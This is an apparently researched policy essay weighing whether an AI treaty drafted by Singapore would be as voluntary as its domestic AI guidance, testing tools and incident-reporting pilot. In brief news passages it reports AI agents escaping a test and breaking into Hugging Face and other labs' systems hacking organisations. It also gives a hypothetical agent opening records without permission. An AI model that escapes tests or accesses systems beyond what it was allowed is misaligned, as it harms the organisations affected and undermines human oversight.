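# Would an AI treaty drafted by Singapore be as voluntary as Singapore's own AI rules?

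## What makes a treaty strong, and how much its drafter decides

Singapore governs artificial intelligence (AI) at home mainly through guidance, testing tools and partnership with companies. It has few legal duties specific to AI developers, an approach called light-touch regulation. Abroad, it has begun to talk about international law. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states must explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

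In the same speech, Balakrishnan called for AI systems to be tested before release. A company in Singapore that ignores a voluntary framework on testing, which is a set of published recommendations, breaks no law. If Singapore wrote a treaty clause on testing, a government that ignored it might be breaking international law or only disregarding advice, depending on the wording. Many other governments would also have a say in that wording.

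### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides the legal strength of international texts into obligation, precision and delegation, and treats each as a matter of degree.

Obligation means that a rule legally binds the state. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, makes an embassy's archives inviolable at all times and in all places. A state that breaks a binding rule is legally responsible whether or not it meant to break it, and owes reparation if the breach causes injury. It also cannot drop the rule just because its preferences have changed. But drafters can soften a binding duty through the treaty's wording. The UN climate convention requires parties to act on emissions while taking their own national priorities into account. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself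 that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

Precision is how exactly a rule sets out what a state must do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is more precise than "do not drive recklessly." Vague rules can work well inside a country because courts fill in their meaning case by case. Between states there is often no court to do this, so the governments whose conduct is in question end up interpreting the rules themselves. If a treaty required "appropriate" testing of AI models, each government would probably decide for itself what counted as appropriate. But a precise rule can still demand little, as a speed limit of 55 changes nothing for a driver who would have gone at 50 anyway.

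Delegation means giving a third party the power to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or make further rules. European governments have delegated a great deal to the European Court of Human Rights, which rules on complaints against them. A treaty that delegates little might set up only a forum for further talks. States can also delegate verification, in which someone other than the party concerned checks that it is keeping a commitment. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, one of Balakrishnan's models for a possible AI institution, as a body that does this.

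The three dimensions vary independently. Abbott and colleagues classify some well-known instruments roughly as follows, but they warn against reading the order as a strict ranking.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
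| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the Rio plan on environment and development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

Whether a text is binding does not determine how precise it is. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which leaves them very wide discretion. Agenda 21 sets out detailed norms on many issues, although the governments that adopted it clearly did not intend to bind themselves.

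*The Concept of International Delegation* points out that exact rules, a sign of strong law, may also mean that states have delegated little. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, for example, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of every crime because it wanted to limit the court's room to interpret.

None of this measures how much a text requires of governments. A treaty that obliged every party to send one official to one meeting a year would be binding and precise but achieve almost nothing. A non-binding declaration can have exactly the same substance as a treaty. Abbott and colleagues also deliberately leave compliance out of their definition, so that researchers can test whether legal form affects governments' behaviour.

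Weak wording is also usually a choice. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states, firms and activists often have good reasons to prefer softer forms. Soft arrangements are common where governments dispute the norms and guard their sovereignty, which describes AI fairly well. A weak text alone is therefore poor evidence that its drafter lacked influence.

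### Framework conventions and protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and creates institutions but leaves most detailed duties to later agreements. A protocol is one of those later agreements, and its duties bind only the states that join it.

The ozone treaties are the standard example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was binding, but most of its commitments were general or only encouraged action, and no institution with independent authority backed it. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added precise, detailed binding rules but still delegated little authority. The parties gradually developed a non-compliance procedure that fell short of third-party dispute settlement but seems to have had some effect on how states behaved. The Kyoto Protocol similarly added more exact commitments to the climate convention.

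An AI treaty written as a "framework convention" would be law from the day it took effect, but it could impose almost no duties on that day. A government wary of hard commitments can join the framework and stay out of the protocols. Stronger obligations also don't always follow. In the whaling regime, Abbott and colleagues observe, the level of legalization stayed much the same over time even as the substance changed. Voluntary texts, however, sometimes lead to binding ones. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights made much of its content binding.

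### What "drafted by Singapore" can mean

A government can have a hand in a treaty in several capacities, and they carry very different amounts of control.

A sponsor puts a proposal before other states, choosing the timing and the opening terms. It can also frame the problem in a way that others later find hard to change. It cannot stop them from rewriting its proposal or introducing rival ones. In September 2026, Singapore sponsored an idea to explore, which is an earlier stage than sponsoring a draft.

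The chair of a treaty negotiation often writes the chair's text, a draft from which the parties bargain. Two Singaporeans have led talks at the UN, Rena Lee on the High Seas Treaty and Burhan Gafoor in a working group on cyber-security, according to Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore*. The chair has more control over the wording than any other participant but has no power to adopt the text.

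Hosts invite the guests and usually shape the programme. Finland and Norway hosted an online leaders' meeting on advanced AI on 28 October 2026, with 22 countries and the European Commission, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The following month, Barbados and the UN co-hosted a summit on AI safety, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A host has no special right to write the outcome unless it also chairs the meeting. The guest list can still matter a lot, because an unwilling state cannot block anything if it is absent.

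A government can also be an ordinary member of a drafting group. It can supply definitions and technical language and object to passages it dislikes, but so can every other member. Its influence is hardest to trace in this role, because a jointly written paragraph seldom shows who wrote which words.

### Where a chair's power comes from, and where it stops

The chair's role has a more developed theory behind it than the others. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) asks why governments that guard their decision-making power jealously hand control of a negotiation to one person. He argues that they do so because large negotiations tend to fail otherwise.

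Part of the trouble is that dozens of states are negotiating many linked issues. They make proposals faster than anyone can compare them, and coalitions shift with the issue under discussion. A chair can put the issues in order and replace the competing drafts with a single negotiating text.

The other part is secrecy. Every government has a bottom line, the worst deal it would still accept, and reason to hide it, because the others could push it there if they knew. But if all of them hide or exaggerate their bottom lines, they may walk away from a deal they would all have accepted. Governments therefore confide in the chair, usually in private one-to-one meetings. The chair comes to know better than any party where agreement is possible, and can draft a compromise to fit.

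A chair can also use those same advantages for its own ends. It decides the order of business and who speaks when, sums up what the meeting has agreed, and can usually draw on a secretariat's legal and technical knowledge. Tallberg assumes that chairs are opportunists. In his model, the chair first helps the parties reach an efficient deal, one that captures all the available shared gains. Several such deals are normally possible, and the chair steers the parties towards the one nearest its own preference.

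There are considerable limits on how much a chair can shape a treaty. A consensus rule, under which a text passes only if no participating state formally objects, leaves the chair fewer possible deals to choose from than majority voting does. Where states elect a chair from among themselves, they can also impose time limits, appoint a co-chair to keep watch, or pick someone whose government holds middling or weak views on the subject. If states choose Singaporean chairs because they expect moderation, a moderate text may reflect the electors' preferences more than the chair's.

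Tallberg (2003), in *The Power of the Presidency*, tested the theory on two European Union negotiations, one chaired by Germany and one by France, and concluded that the chair both made agreement easier and influenced who gained from it. He later examined trade, security and environmental talks too, but most of his material came from the European Union, and Tallberg (2009) asks how far findings from so unusual a body apply to other negotiations. The Union's presidency rotates, and according to Tallberg, governments give a rotating chair more latitude because each of them will get a turn. An elected chair of a UN negotiation on AI would therefore probably have less.

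Sociological institutionalists, a rival school, doubt that chairs are opportunistic at all. They argue that chairs try to be impartial, as people expect them to be, and persuade through the standing of their office and the quality of their arguments. A Singaporean chair who followed that norm would set aside Singapore's regulatory preferences.

### A worked example

Suppose we rate the strength of an AI treaty from 0 (an empty text) to 10 (exact, binding duties under outside inspection). In this invented example, state A will accept anything from 0 to 3 and state B anything from 0 to 5. A group of other states will accept 2 to 9, since they see no use in a text weaker than 2.

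All of them can agree only on a treaty between 2 and 3, because the group won't accept less than 2 and state A won't accept more than 3. A drafter who wants a very light treaty, say a 1, can get no lower than 2, and one who wants an 8 can get no higher than 3. The choice of drafter therefore changes the treaty by at most one point on a ten-point scale.

If state A, the most reluctant, leaves, the range becomes 2 to 5. The bold drafter now gets 5, while the timid drafter still gets 2. The strongest possible text has risen by two points, but the actual text only becomes stronger if the drafter or someone else in the negotiations wants it to. A drafter's outlook therefore matters most when the least willing states are not taking part.

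The drafter can also use private information. Suppose state A falsely claims it will go no higher than 1, while the others need at least 2. The talks look hopeless, but if A has privately told the chair its real limit, the chair can propose 2.5 and rescue the talks. Without that proposal there would be no treaty, so the drafter contributes more here than the one point suggests.

A single scale is a simplification, because drafters work with obligation, precision and delegation at once. A government that refuses a binding and exact duty might accept one that is binding but vague, or exact but voluntary. A skilful drafter can look for such trades and perhaps find a deal where the simple model shows none. The ranges may also shift during the talks, if the sociological school is right that arguments change what governments want.

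### Two hypotheses, and how to tell them apart

The example suggests two rival hypotheses about a Singapore-drafted treaty. The first is that the drafter's philosophy determines the treaty's strength, so a country that prefers voluntary rules at home will write voluntary or undemanding ones for the world. There is some sign that Singapore applies this preference internationally. At the October meeting, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents and said he favoured "a practical and flexible approach" over an elaborate new architecture at the outset, The Straits Times reported. The second hypothesis is that the treaty's strength depends on what the least willing necessary party will accept, regardless of who drafts it.

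Much depends on which states count as necessary. A treaty that scores 5 without state A does not bind state A. If A is home to the companies building the most capable models, the other governments may reasonably prefer a treaty that scores 3 and includes A, though they may not if the purpose is to set a standard that A might join later. The United States and China are the obvious candidates for A in any treaty on advanced AI, and a drafter who insists on having both can make the treaty no stronger than both will accept.

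When a drafter that prefers light regulation negotiates with reluctant great powers, a weak treaty doesn't show whether the drafter's domestic philosophy or the great powers' reluctance made it weak. A strong, binding treaty negotiated under a Singaporean chair would be evidence against the idea that domestic philosophy decides a treaty's strength. A weak treaty drafted by Singapore would support that idea if the other states had been ready to accept more.

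Four questions bring out the difference in any text that Singapore has written, chaired, signed or proposed:

- Was it binding?
- How precise was it?
- Who checks that the parties keep to it?
- Who pushed it that way?

Readers can usually answer the first three questions from the treaty's text. The last requires other evidence, such as earlier drafts, recorded objections, or what the same states agreed to under a different chair.

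## What Singapore proposed at the United Nations in September 2026

Singapore has not yet submitted a draft AI treaty. The closest evidence of what it would write is what its ministers said and signed in autumn 2026. On 21 September, five days before Balakrishnan's speech, Wong signed a leaders' statement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at the time). He proposed an incident-reporting pilot in October.

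### How firm the convention idea was

Balakrishnan had raised the idea the day before his speech, at an Asia Society discussion in New York. "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" he asked, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). He described the negotiations on the law of the sea and climate change as difficult but necessary.

In the speech, his wording became more cautious as the commitments became larger. He said states "must" formulate new rules for new technologies and should be prepared to create new institutions "if necessary", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times. On a treaty, he said they must "explore all options, including the idea" of a framework convention. He told Singaporean reporters afterwards that it was too early to conclude whether a convention was needed, though "at least the discussions have begun", CNA reported.

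The headlines were firmer than this. CNA and The Straits Times used "proposes", and IANS used "urges". A government that wants a UN treaty normally asks the General Assembly for a resolution that opens negotiations and sets a mandate and timetable. Neither CNA nor The Straits Times reported such a request.

Even so, Singapore's position seems to have moved. *Renewing Our Commitment to Multilateralism in an Era of Turbulence* (Balakrishnan, 2025), the previous year's national statement, supported preparing the UN to harness AI "as a force for good". At a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, opened with the building blocks of AI adoption, such as reliable infrastructure and good data (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention*, 2026). That same month, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where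 developers share AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own systems had hacked other organisations. The timing suggests that these incidents helped change Singapore's emphasis. Singapore was not alone, as Turkey's president used his UN address to call for a common legal framework for AI.

### The speech, element by element

The table sorts the points in Balakrishnan's speech, as CNA and The Straits Times reported them, by whether he presented each as a legal duty, as voluntary, or as something to decide later. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN body that sets technical standards for telecommunications.

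| Element | What Balakrishnan said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control over autonomous systems; rogue actors making weapons of mass destruction; political, social and economic upheaval | Describes the problem; no duty |
| Testing | Rigorous testing and evaluation before deployment | Left open |
| Limits | Clear limits on what autonomous systems can do | Left open |
| Human intervention | Ways to step in when systems misbehave; humans stay in control and accountable | Left open |
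| Scientific cooperation | A shared understanding of risks and comparable test methods | Voluntary by implication, since it could start while governments disagree about rules |
| Incident reporting | Quick reporting of serious incidents across borders | Left open; voluntary in Wong's October version |
| Institution | May be needed, with some functions of the ITU and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Left open, including which functions |
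| A stake for all states | Any durable arrangement must give them one | A condition for the talks; no duty |
| Halt to AI development | Too late | Ruled out |
| Framework convention | An option to explore | Binding if states adopted it; no decision to seek it |

None of these is a binding obligation. Balakrishnan used strong words, such as "we need clear limits", but a minister can say that something is needed without saying that the law should require it. The passages on testing, limits and human intervention would fit equally well in a treaty or a voluntary guide for companies.

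The speech was least specific about the institution. A body that only publishes technical standards can leave governments free to ignore them, but governments are much more reluctant to accept one that sends its own people to check, as the IAEA does. Balakrishnan wanted "some of the functions" of such bodies. The sentence quoted in The Straits Times mentions only setting technical standards, while CNA's paraphrase adds the IAEA's verification work. A Singaporean draft could therefore include anything from a standards committee to an inspectorate and still match the speech.

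He also wanted every state to have a meaningful part in the arrangement, including those without advanced models, great wealth or large arsenals. He favoured the UN because it is the only top-level institution with universal membership. Small states would probably see a UN treaty as more legitimate, but more governments would take part in the negotiations, and under a consensus rule any of them could block a demanding clause.

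A halt was the only option he ruled out. At the General Assembly, he gave practical reasons, namely the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. At the Asia Society, he presented it as his own conviction, saying he did not believe in a halt, or even in "just putting the brakes on AI". The difference matters for the two hypotheses. If great-power rivalry were the only obstacle, an agreement between Washington and Beijing to stop would remove it. If he opposes a halt out of conviction, he would still oppose it after such an agreement, and Singapore might then hold out for a weaker treaty than the great powers would accept.

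For now, both reasons lead to the same text, with no pause in development and probably no ceiling on capabilities. That limits how much a treaty could demand, but the treaty could still be binding. For example, states could allow development to continue and still legally commit to testing every frontier model before release.

Balakrishnan explained the combination by comparing AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes and shared traffic rules as well as a powerful engine. He said rules give people the confidence to move faster. This reasoning holds as long as safety and speed don't conflict. They can conflict when a test finds a dangerous ability in a finished model and someone has to decide whether to hold back the release. A treaty would have to specify whether the company, its government or an international body makes that decision, but in the accounts of the speech, he did not say who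 should.

### What Singapore signed

Singapore had already put its name to somewhat more specific language. Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, and the full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders who signed it made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
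2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

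The word "binding" does not occur in the Call, although several news organisations described it as asking for binding measures. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders urged "binding safety measures". The Straits Times wrote of binding government oversight, and cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* wrote of an institution that would set binding standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) more accurately reports that the Call is not a binding regulation and does not create an agency or a compulsory testing regime.

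The confusion probably comes from the word "mandatory", which appears in the Call's demand that companies develop protocols. Testing can be mandatory under a company's internal policy, which the company can later rewrite, or under a law passed by a government. The Call is compatible with both, so Singapore could sign it and still not require developers at home to give evaluators access to their models.

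Other terms are just as vague. The leaders did not define a capability threshold, a qualified evaluator or sufficient access. The proposed institution would "enable" verification, which could mean inspecting laboratories or only publishing methods. Still, the Call applies the word "mandatory" to testing and puts verification on the UN's agenda, and Wong accepted both. In a Facebook post the next day, he wrote that AI risks cross borders and that effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He added that governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries.

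Reports also differ on who signed. The list published at launch has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister and one is the president of the European Commission, so it represents 20 states and the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gave the number as 21 countries. The Straits Times reported that another 11 countries, including France and Switzerland, had endorsed the Call by 28 October, while The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* counted nine. Either count brings the total at that point to about 30 states, not including the United States or China.

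Singapore was the only signatory from East, South or South-East Asia at launch. The Straits Times also described it as the only Asian country involved, which is wrong because Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were on the list from the first day. The newspaper may have meant only East, South and South-East Asia.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. He told cash.ch that the European Union and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and anti-hacking laws, and by making developers liable. He believed that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible conduct.

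Spielkamp has a point about timing, and it applies even more to a convention that states have only begun to discuss. But his remedy depends on the governments with jurisdiction over the developers. Singapore cannot prosecute an American laboratory for what it does in California, and neither can most of the other signatories. For these states, an international agreement may be one of the few ways to influence how the laboratories behave.

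### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Wong made Singapore's most concrete suggestion, an AI incident reporting pilot, at the October leaders' meeting, a follow-up to the Call. Interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share about each incident, then work out how to collect and exchange that information securely. The pilot would show what works and build confidence "before considering a wider framework", according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

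Wong took the idea from aviation, where airlines and investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them, but governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures. For example, a hospital might catch an AI agent trying to open records it had no permission to see. Existing rules may not require the hospital to report this because nobody was harmed, but other hospitals using the same model would want to know.

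The Call asked governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and Wong's pilot would also include near misses and reports from users. Because users can report without the developer's help, the scheme could start in countries that have no frontier laboratory. Users can describe what a model did, but they usually can't see its training or the developer's internal test results.

"Participation and adoption can remain voluntary", Wong said, so that countries could contribute according to their interests and capabilities. Small groups of countries from different regions would lead separate workstreams. Neither CNA nor The Straits Times reported a date or condition for moving from the pilot to the wider framework.

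### Singapore's domestic method, or normal diplomacy?

Singapore often runs a trial before writing a rule for AI at home, and Wong's proposal seems to apply the same method with governments as the participants. CADE's *Singapore unveils new AI governance initiatives to strengthen global safety standards* describes a Global AI Assurance Pilot for testing generative AI applications and a joint testing exercise with Japan. In September 2026, Teo wrote that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. She began with the tools Singapore already had, including a testing toolkit and reference guides for companies, and said the country would keep testing and learning.

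Singapore also tends to start small in fields other than AI. In the General Assembly speech, Balakrishnan said that countries could keep cooperating in flexible groups where wider agreement was not yet possible. He gave two Asia-Pacific trade pacts as examples, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership and the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that the aim was to widen participation over time and eventually bring such arrangements into the multilateral system. He took the same view of the AI guardrails emerging from talks between the American and Chinese presidents. When critics complained that these were thin, he replied that "you need to start somewhere".

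But both trade pacts are treaties, so their members took on legal duties towards each other from the start. Wong's pilot has a similarly small membership but no legal duties. Singapore's general diplomacy can explain why he wanted to begin with a few willing countries, but not why participation should be voluntary. That choice more closely resembles Singapore's domestic AI policy.

Under Wong's plan, states would use the pilot to work out exact categories and procedures first and leave the question of law until later. The ozone treaties took the opposite order, with the binding framework coming before the exact rules. A pilot can start within months, and drafters can learn from it which definitions work in practice. A convention takes longer, but it creates a permanent forum where states that want stronger rules can keep asking for them, whereas a pilot can end without leaving one. Singapore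 could pursue both at once, since a voluntary trial doesn't prevent talks on a convention.

Aviation is an imperfect precedent for postponing the law. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* traces some of the first international aviation rules to the Paris Convention of 1919. The Chicago Convention of 1944 then led to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, in 1947. In the years between, national laws, bilateral agreements and earlier conventions governed aircraft. Aviation therefore developed under partial rules, which supports Wong's patience, but those rules included treaties from early on.

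Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told the newspaper that safety investigations under the present system aim to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame. He thought this culture of learning was particularly relevant to AI. That culture may be hard to reproduce in a voluntary scheme, because a company that reports its own near miss gives regulators, litigants and competitors something to use against it. A promise of protection means little unless the law backs it. Wong recognised part of the problem when he said reporting should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. Shahidi also warned against waiting for a catastrophe before building "the safety architecture", which is a reason to put a time limit on the pilot.

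### Who made these texts soft?

Applied to the speech, the Call and the pilot, the first three questions have fairly short answers.

| | Binding? | How precise? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly speech | No | Low | Possibly a new institution, with undecided powers |
| Call for Control | No | Low | Independent evaluators would check companies; states would explore an institution |
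| Incident-reporting pilot | No | Could become high once countries agree on categories | No outside checker proposed |

The fourth question, who pushed each of them that way, is harder to answer. Singapore's preferences alone don't explain why the Call is non-binding. Finland and Norway initiated it, and Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and several other signatories belong to the European Union, which has a binding AI law. Texts that leaders release on the sidelines of a UN meeting are normally non-binding, because leaders can agree on them quickly and no parliament has to ratify them. Singapore may have asked for softer or stronger wording, but the published text gives no sign of either.

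France provided a similar case in November, when President Emmanuel Macron's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration on building AI that is safe and widely available. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth. France, too, is subject to the European Union's AI law, so a government evidently doesn't need a light-touch policy at home to sponsor a non-binding text abroad. Balakrishnan had been sceptical of promises about shutdown in September, when he told the Asia Society audience that anyone claiming "absolute control of the kill switch" was fooling them.

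The pilot is better evidence that Singapore's own outlook matters. Wong chose its terms, and he was speaking at a follow-up to a statement whose signatories had already endorsed mandatory testing and the possibility of international verification. Neither the United States nor China had signed that statement, so a scheme among its supporters did not obviously need their consent. Wong could have proposed that participating governments commit to reporting serious incidents to one another, but he proposed a voluntary trial.

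There are other explanations. Wong may have wanted a scheme that absent governments could join later without much risk, which would fit his wish to involve more countries. Some leaders at the meeting may have privately opposed a reporting duty, and he may have known it. Singapore's response if another participant asks to make reporting compulsory would help show which explanation is right. If Singapore resisted a duty that the rest of the group was ready to accept, its domestic philosophy would be the likely reason, but if it agreed, the voluntary pilot was probably just a way to get started.

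## Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks and testing tools

Companies in Singapore would recognise the voluntary terms of Wong's pilot. Since 2019, the government has published guides for companies that use AI. It has also built software for testing AI systems and set up programmes that introduce companies to outside testers. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) calls this quasi-regulation, in which a government tries to influence businesses without making formal rules. The paper adds that Singapore's government can legislate quickly when it sees a need, which may give its advice more weight than similar advice has elsewhere.

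| Instrument | Author or operator | Intended users | What a firm loses by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Governance Framework (2019, second edition 2020) | Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency | Companies deploying AI | Nothing directly |
| Framework for generative AI (2024) | The government | Developers and users of AI that produces text or images | Nothing directly |
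| Framework for agentic AI (2026) | IMDA | Organisations deploying AI agents | Nothing directly |
| AI Verify (2022) | IMDA and the data protection commission at first, now the AI Verify Foundation | Companies testing their own systems, and auditors | A standard report to show customers |
| Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025), now a "sandbox" | IMDA and the Foundation | Companies with generative AI applications, and testing firms | An introduction to a tester, perhaps part of the fee |
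| AI Safety Institute | A national institute | Policymakers and researchers | Nothing directly, as developers cooperate by choice |

A company that ignores the guides breaks no law, though it must still obey general laws such as those on data protection. But it may lose business. The legal scholar Lim How Khang argues in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that voluntary guidance could become a requirement in practice if public agencies, insurers and corporate customers start to expect companies to follow it.

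### The guides

IMDA launched the first Model Framework at the World Economic Forum in 2019. According to Allen and colleagues, Singapore used the launch to advertise itself as open for business and to claim an early role in setting some minimum standards. Officials developed the guidance with companies, partly so that regulators could understand the technology before deciding what rules it might eventually need. The framework's principles are broad. Phua, a senior official, gave human-centric, explainable and transparent design as examples in *Steps taken to reduce the risks of AI and its potential harms*. Writing shortly before the generative AI version came out in 2024, Phua expected it to divide responsibility more clearly among the companies that help develop an AI system.

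The 2026 version covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access and do, require human approval for riskier actions, test the agent before deployment and monitor it afterwards, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. Teo gave the example of a shopping agent that a malicious website tricks into buying something. A company following the framework might cap the agent's spending or have the customer confirm each purchase.

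Teo told an audience that the errors and risks of AI agents are "honestly not completely well understood", Fintech News Singapore reported. She wanted the government to begin with uses "that are not very high risk", according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). Officials also plan to work with companies that help clients deploy agents and to revise the framework based on what they learn, according to Techgoondu's *Learning through usage Singapore seeks AI quantum computing edge* (2026).

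Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked when these voluntary measures will become compulsory. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) named no trigger and promised to keep monitoring how sectors use agents. In February, Cai Yinzhou had asked how the ministry would audit AI models against the Model Framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing and described no audit.

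When Cai asked in August about compulsory rules for high-consequence uses, MDDI (2026) referred him to its July answer to another member. There, MDDI (2026) had said that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. The ministry gave no thresholds, so a company can't tell from this answer when voluntary guidance might become law.

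### What happens in an AI Verify test

Suppose a bank wants to test a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. With AI Verify, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. The bank decides what its final report should contain. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, this choice determines which tests and checks it needs to complete.
2. It loads a saved copy of the model into the software, together with test data and settings.
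3. The software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. These are black-box tests, which study the model's outputs without examining its inner workings. They might compare error rates for men and women, estimate which facts about an applicant matter most, and see whether slightly altered data changes the prediction.
4. Staff work through checklists covering 11 principles, including safety, security, accountability and human oversight, and record their evidence.
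5. The software combines the results in a summary report. The bank can use it to find gaps or to reassure customers, but an edited version no longer counts as an AI Verify report, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report*.

The bank submits nothing to the government. At the toolkit's launch, MDDI said companies would test themselves so that their data and models stayed in their own operating environment.

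The checklists in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* contain 106 checks, ranging from 17 on safety to one on explainability. One transparency check concerns what people affected by a system should know about its purpose, limitations and risks. The company should write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the policy document is the evidence it needs. A bank, for example, could therefore complete the check without showing that loan applicants understood what it told them.

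The toolkit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)", according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). It sets no limit on the gap between men's and women's error rates in the bank's model. No regulator expects the report, and a bad one carries no legal penalty. Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* describes the tool as a way for developers to demonstrate their own claims about a system. If the bank's model had poor fairness results, the report would show them accurately, but the bank could choose not to publish it.

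There is some justification for not setting a pass mark. Lending and medical models may need different measures of fairness, and government approval could mislead people into thinking a system was safe. MDDI warned at the launch that a tested system might still have risks or biases. But a treaty clause built this way would specify the paperwork precisely and let each company decide how much risk was too much.

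### Bringing in outside testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot added testers from outside the company. IMDA and the Foundation announced it in Paris in February 2025, participants tested generative AI applications in March and April, and the organisers presented the lessons in May. In July, they announced a successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which is meant to match companies using generative AI with specialist testers.

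Regulators can take part in the sandbox, at least as observers, but a company can keep them out, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Regulators who attend are not expected to give "regulatory certainty", so a company can't assume that good results will satisfy them later. The option to exclude regulators makes joining less risky for a company with something to hide, but it also means that a regulator may never hear about the worst results.

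Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* reported that in October 2026 IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms, a testing guide for AI agents and a taskforce on AI-enabled cyber threats. The Foundation assesses a firm's technical competence, finances and readiness to do the work, and accredits it for 12 months. The assessment does not cover ongoing monitoring or risks that arise when an AI system's behaviour changes after testing.

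This scheme is closer to verification than AI Verify's self-testing because someone other than the company can do the checking, though the company still decides whether to hire a tester. The scheme could still be useful to treaty drafters, because the Call for Control left "qualified" evaluators undefined and Singapore now has working criteria for deciding who qualifies.

### How far the tests reach dangerous abilities

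The 2023 version of AI Verify could not test generative AI. The Foundation filled part of the gap in 2024 with Project Moonshot, a tool for testing applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It tests a model with standard questions and also runs red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. One sample question, used to check whether the application gets facts about Singapore right, is whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish with braised chicken.

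Moonshot's core tests cover false information, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are written to get round a model's safeguards. These are sensible concerns for a company launching a customer-service chatbot, but none of the tests directly measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a power company's systems or evade human control. The adversarial tests come closest, but they show whether the safeguards hold, with little about what the model could do once they fail.

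The new guide for agents comes closer to addressing the problem. It covers systems that might access sensitive information without permission or take unintended actions, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). But the guide is for organisations, which usually get an agent only after its developer has finished building it. OpenAI's agents had escaped from the developer's own tests when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a deployer's checks would have come too late.

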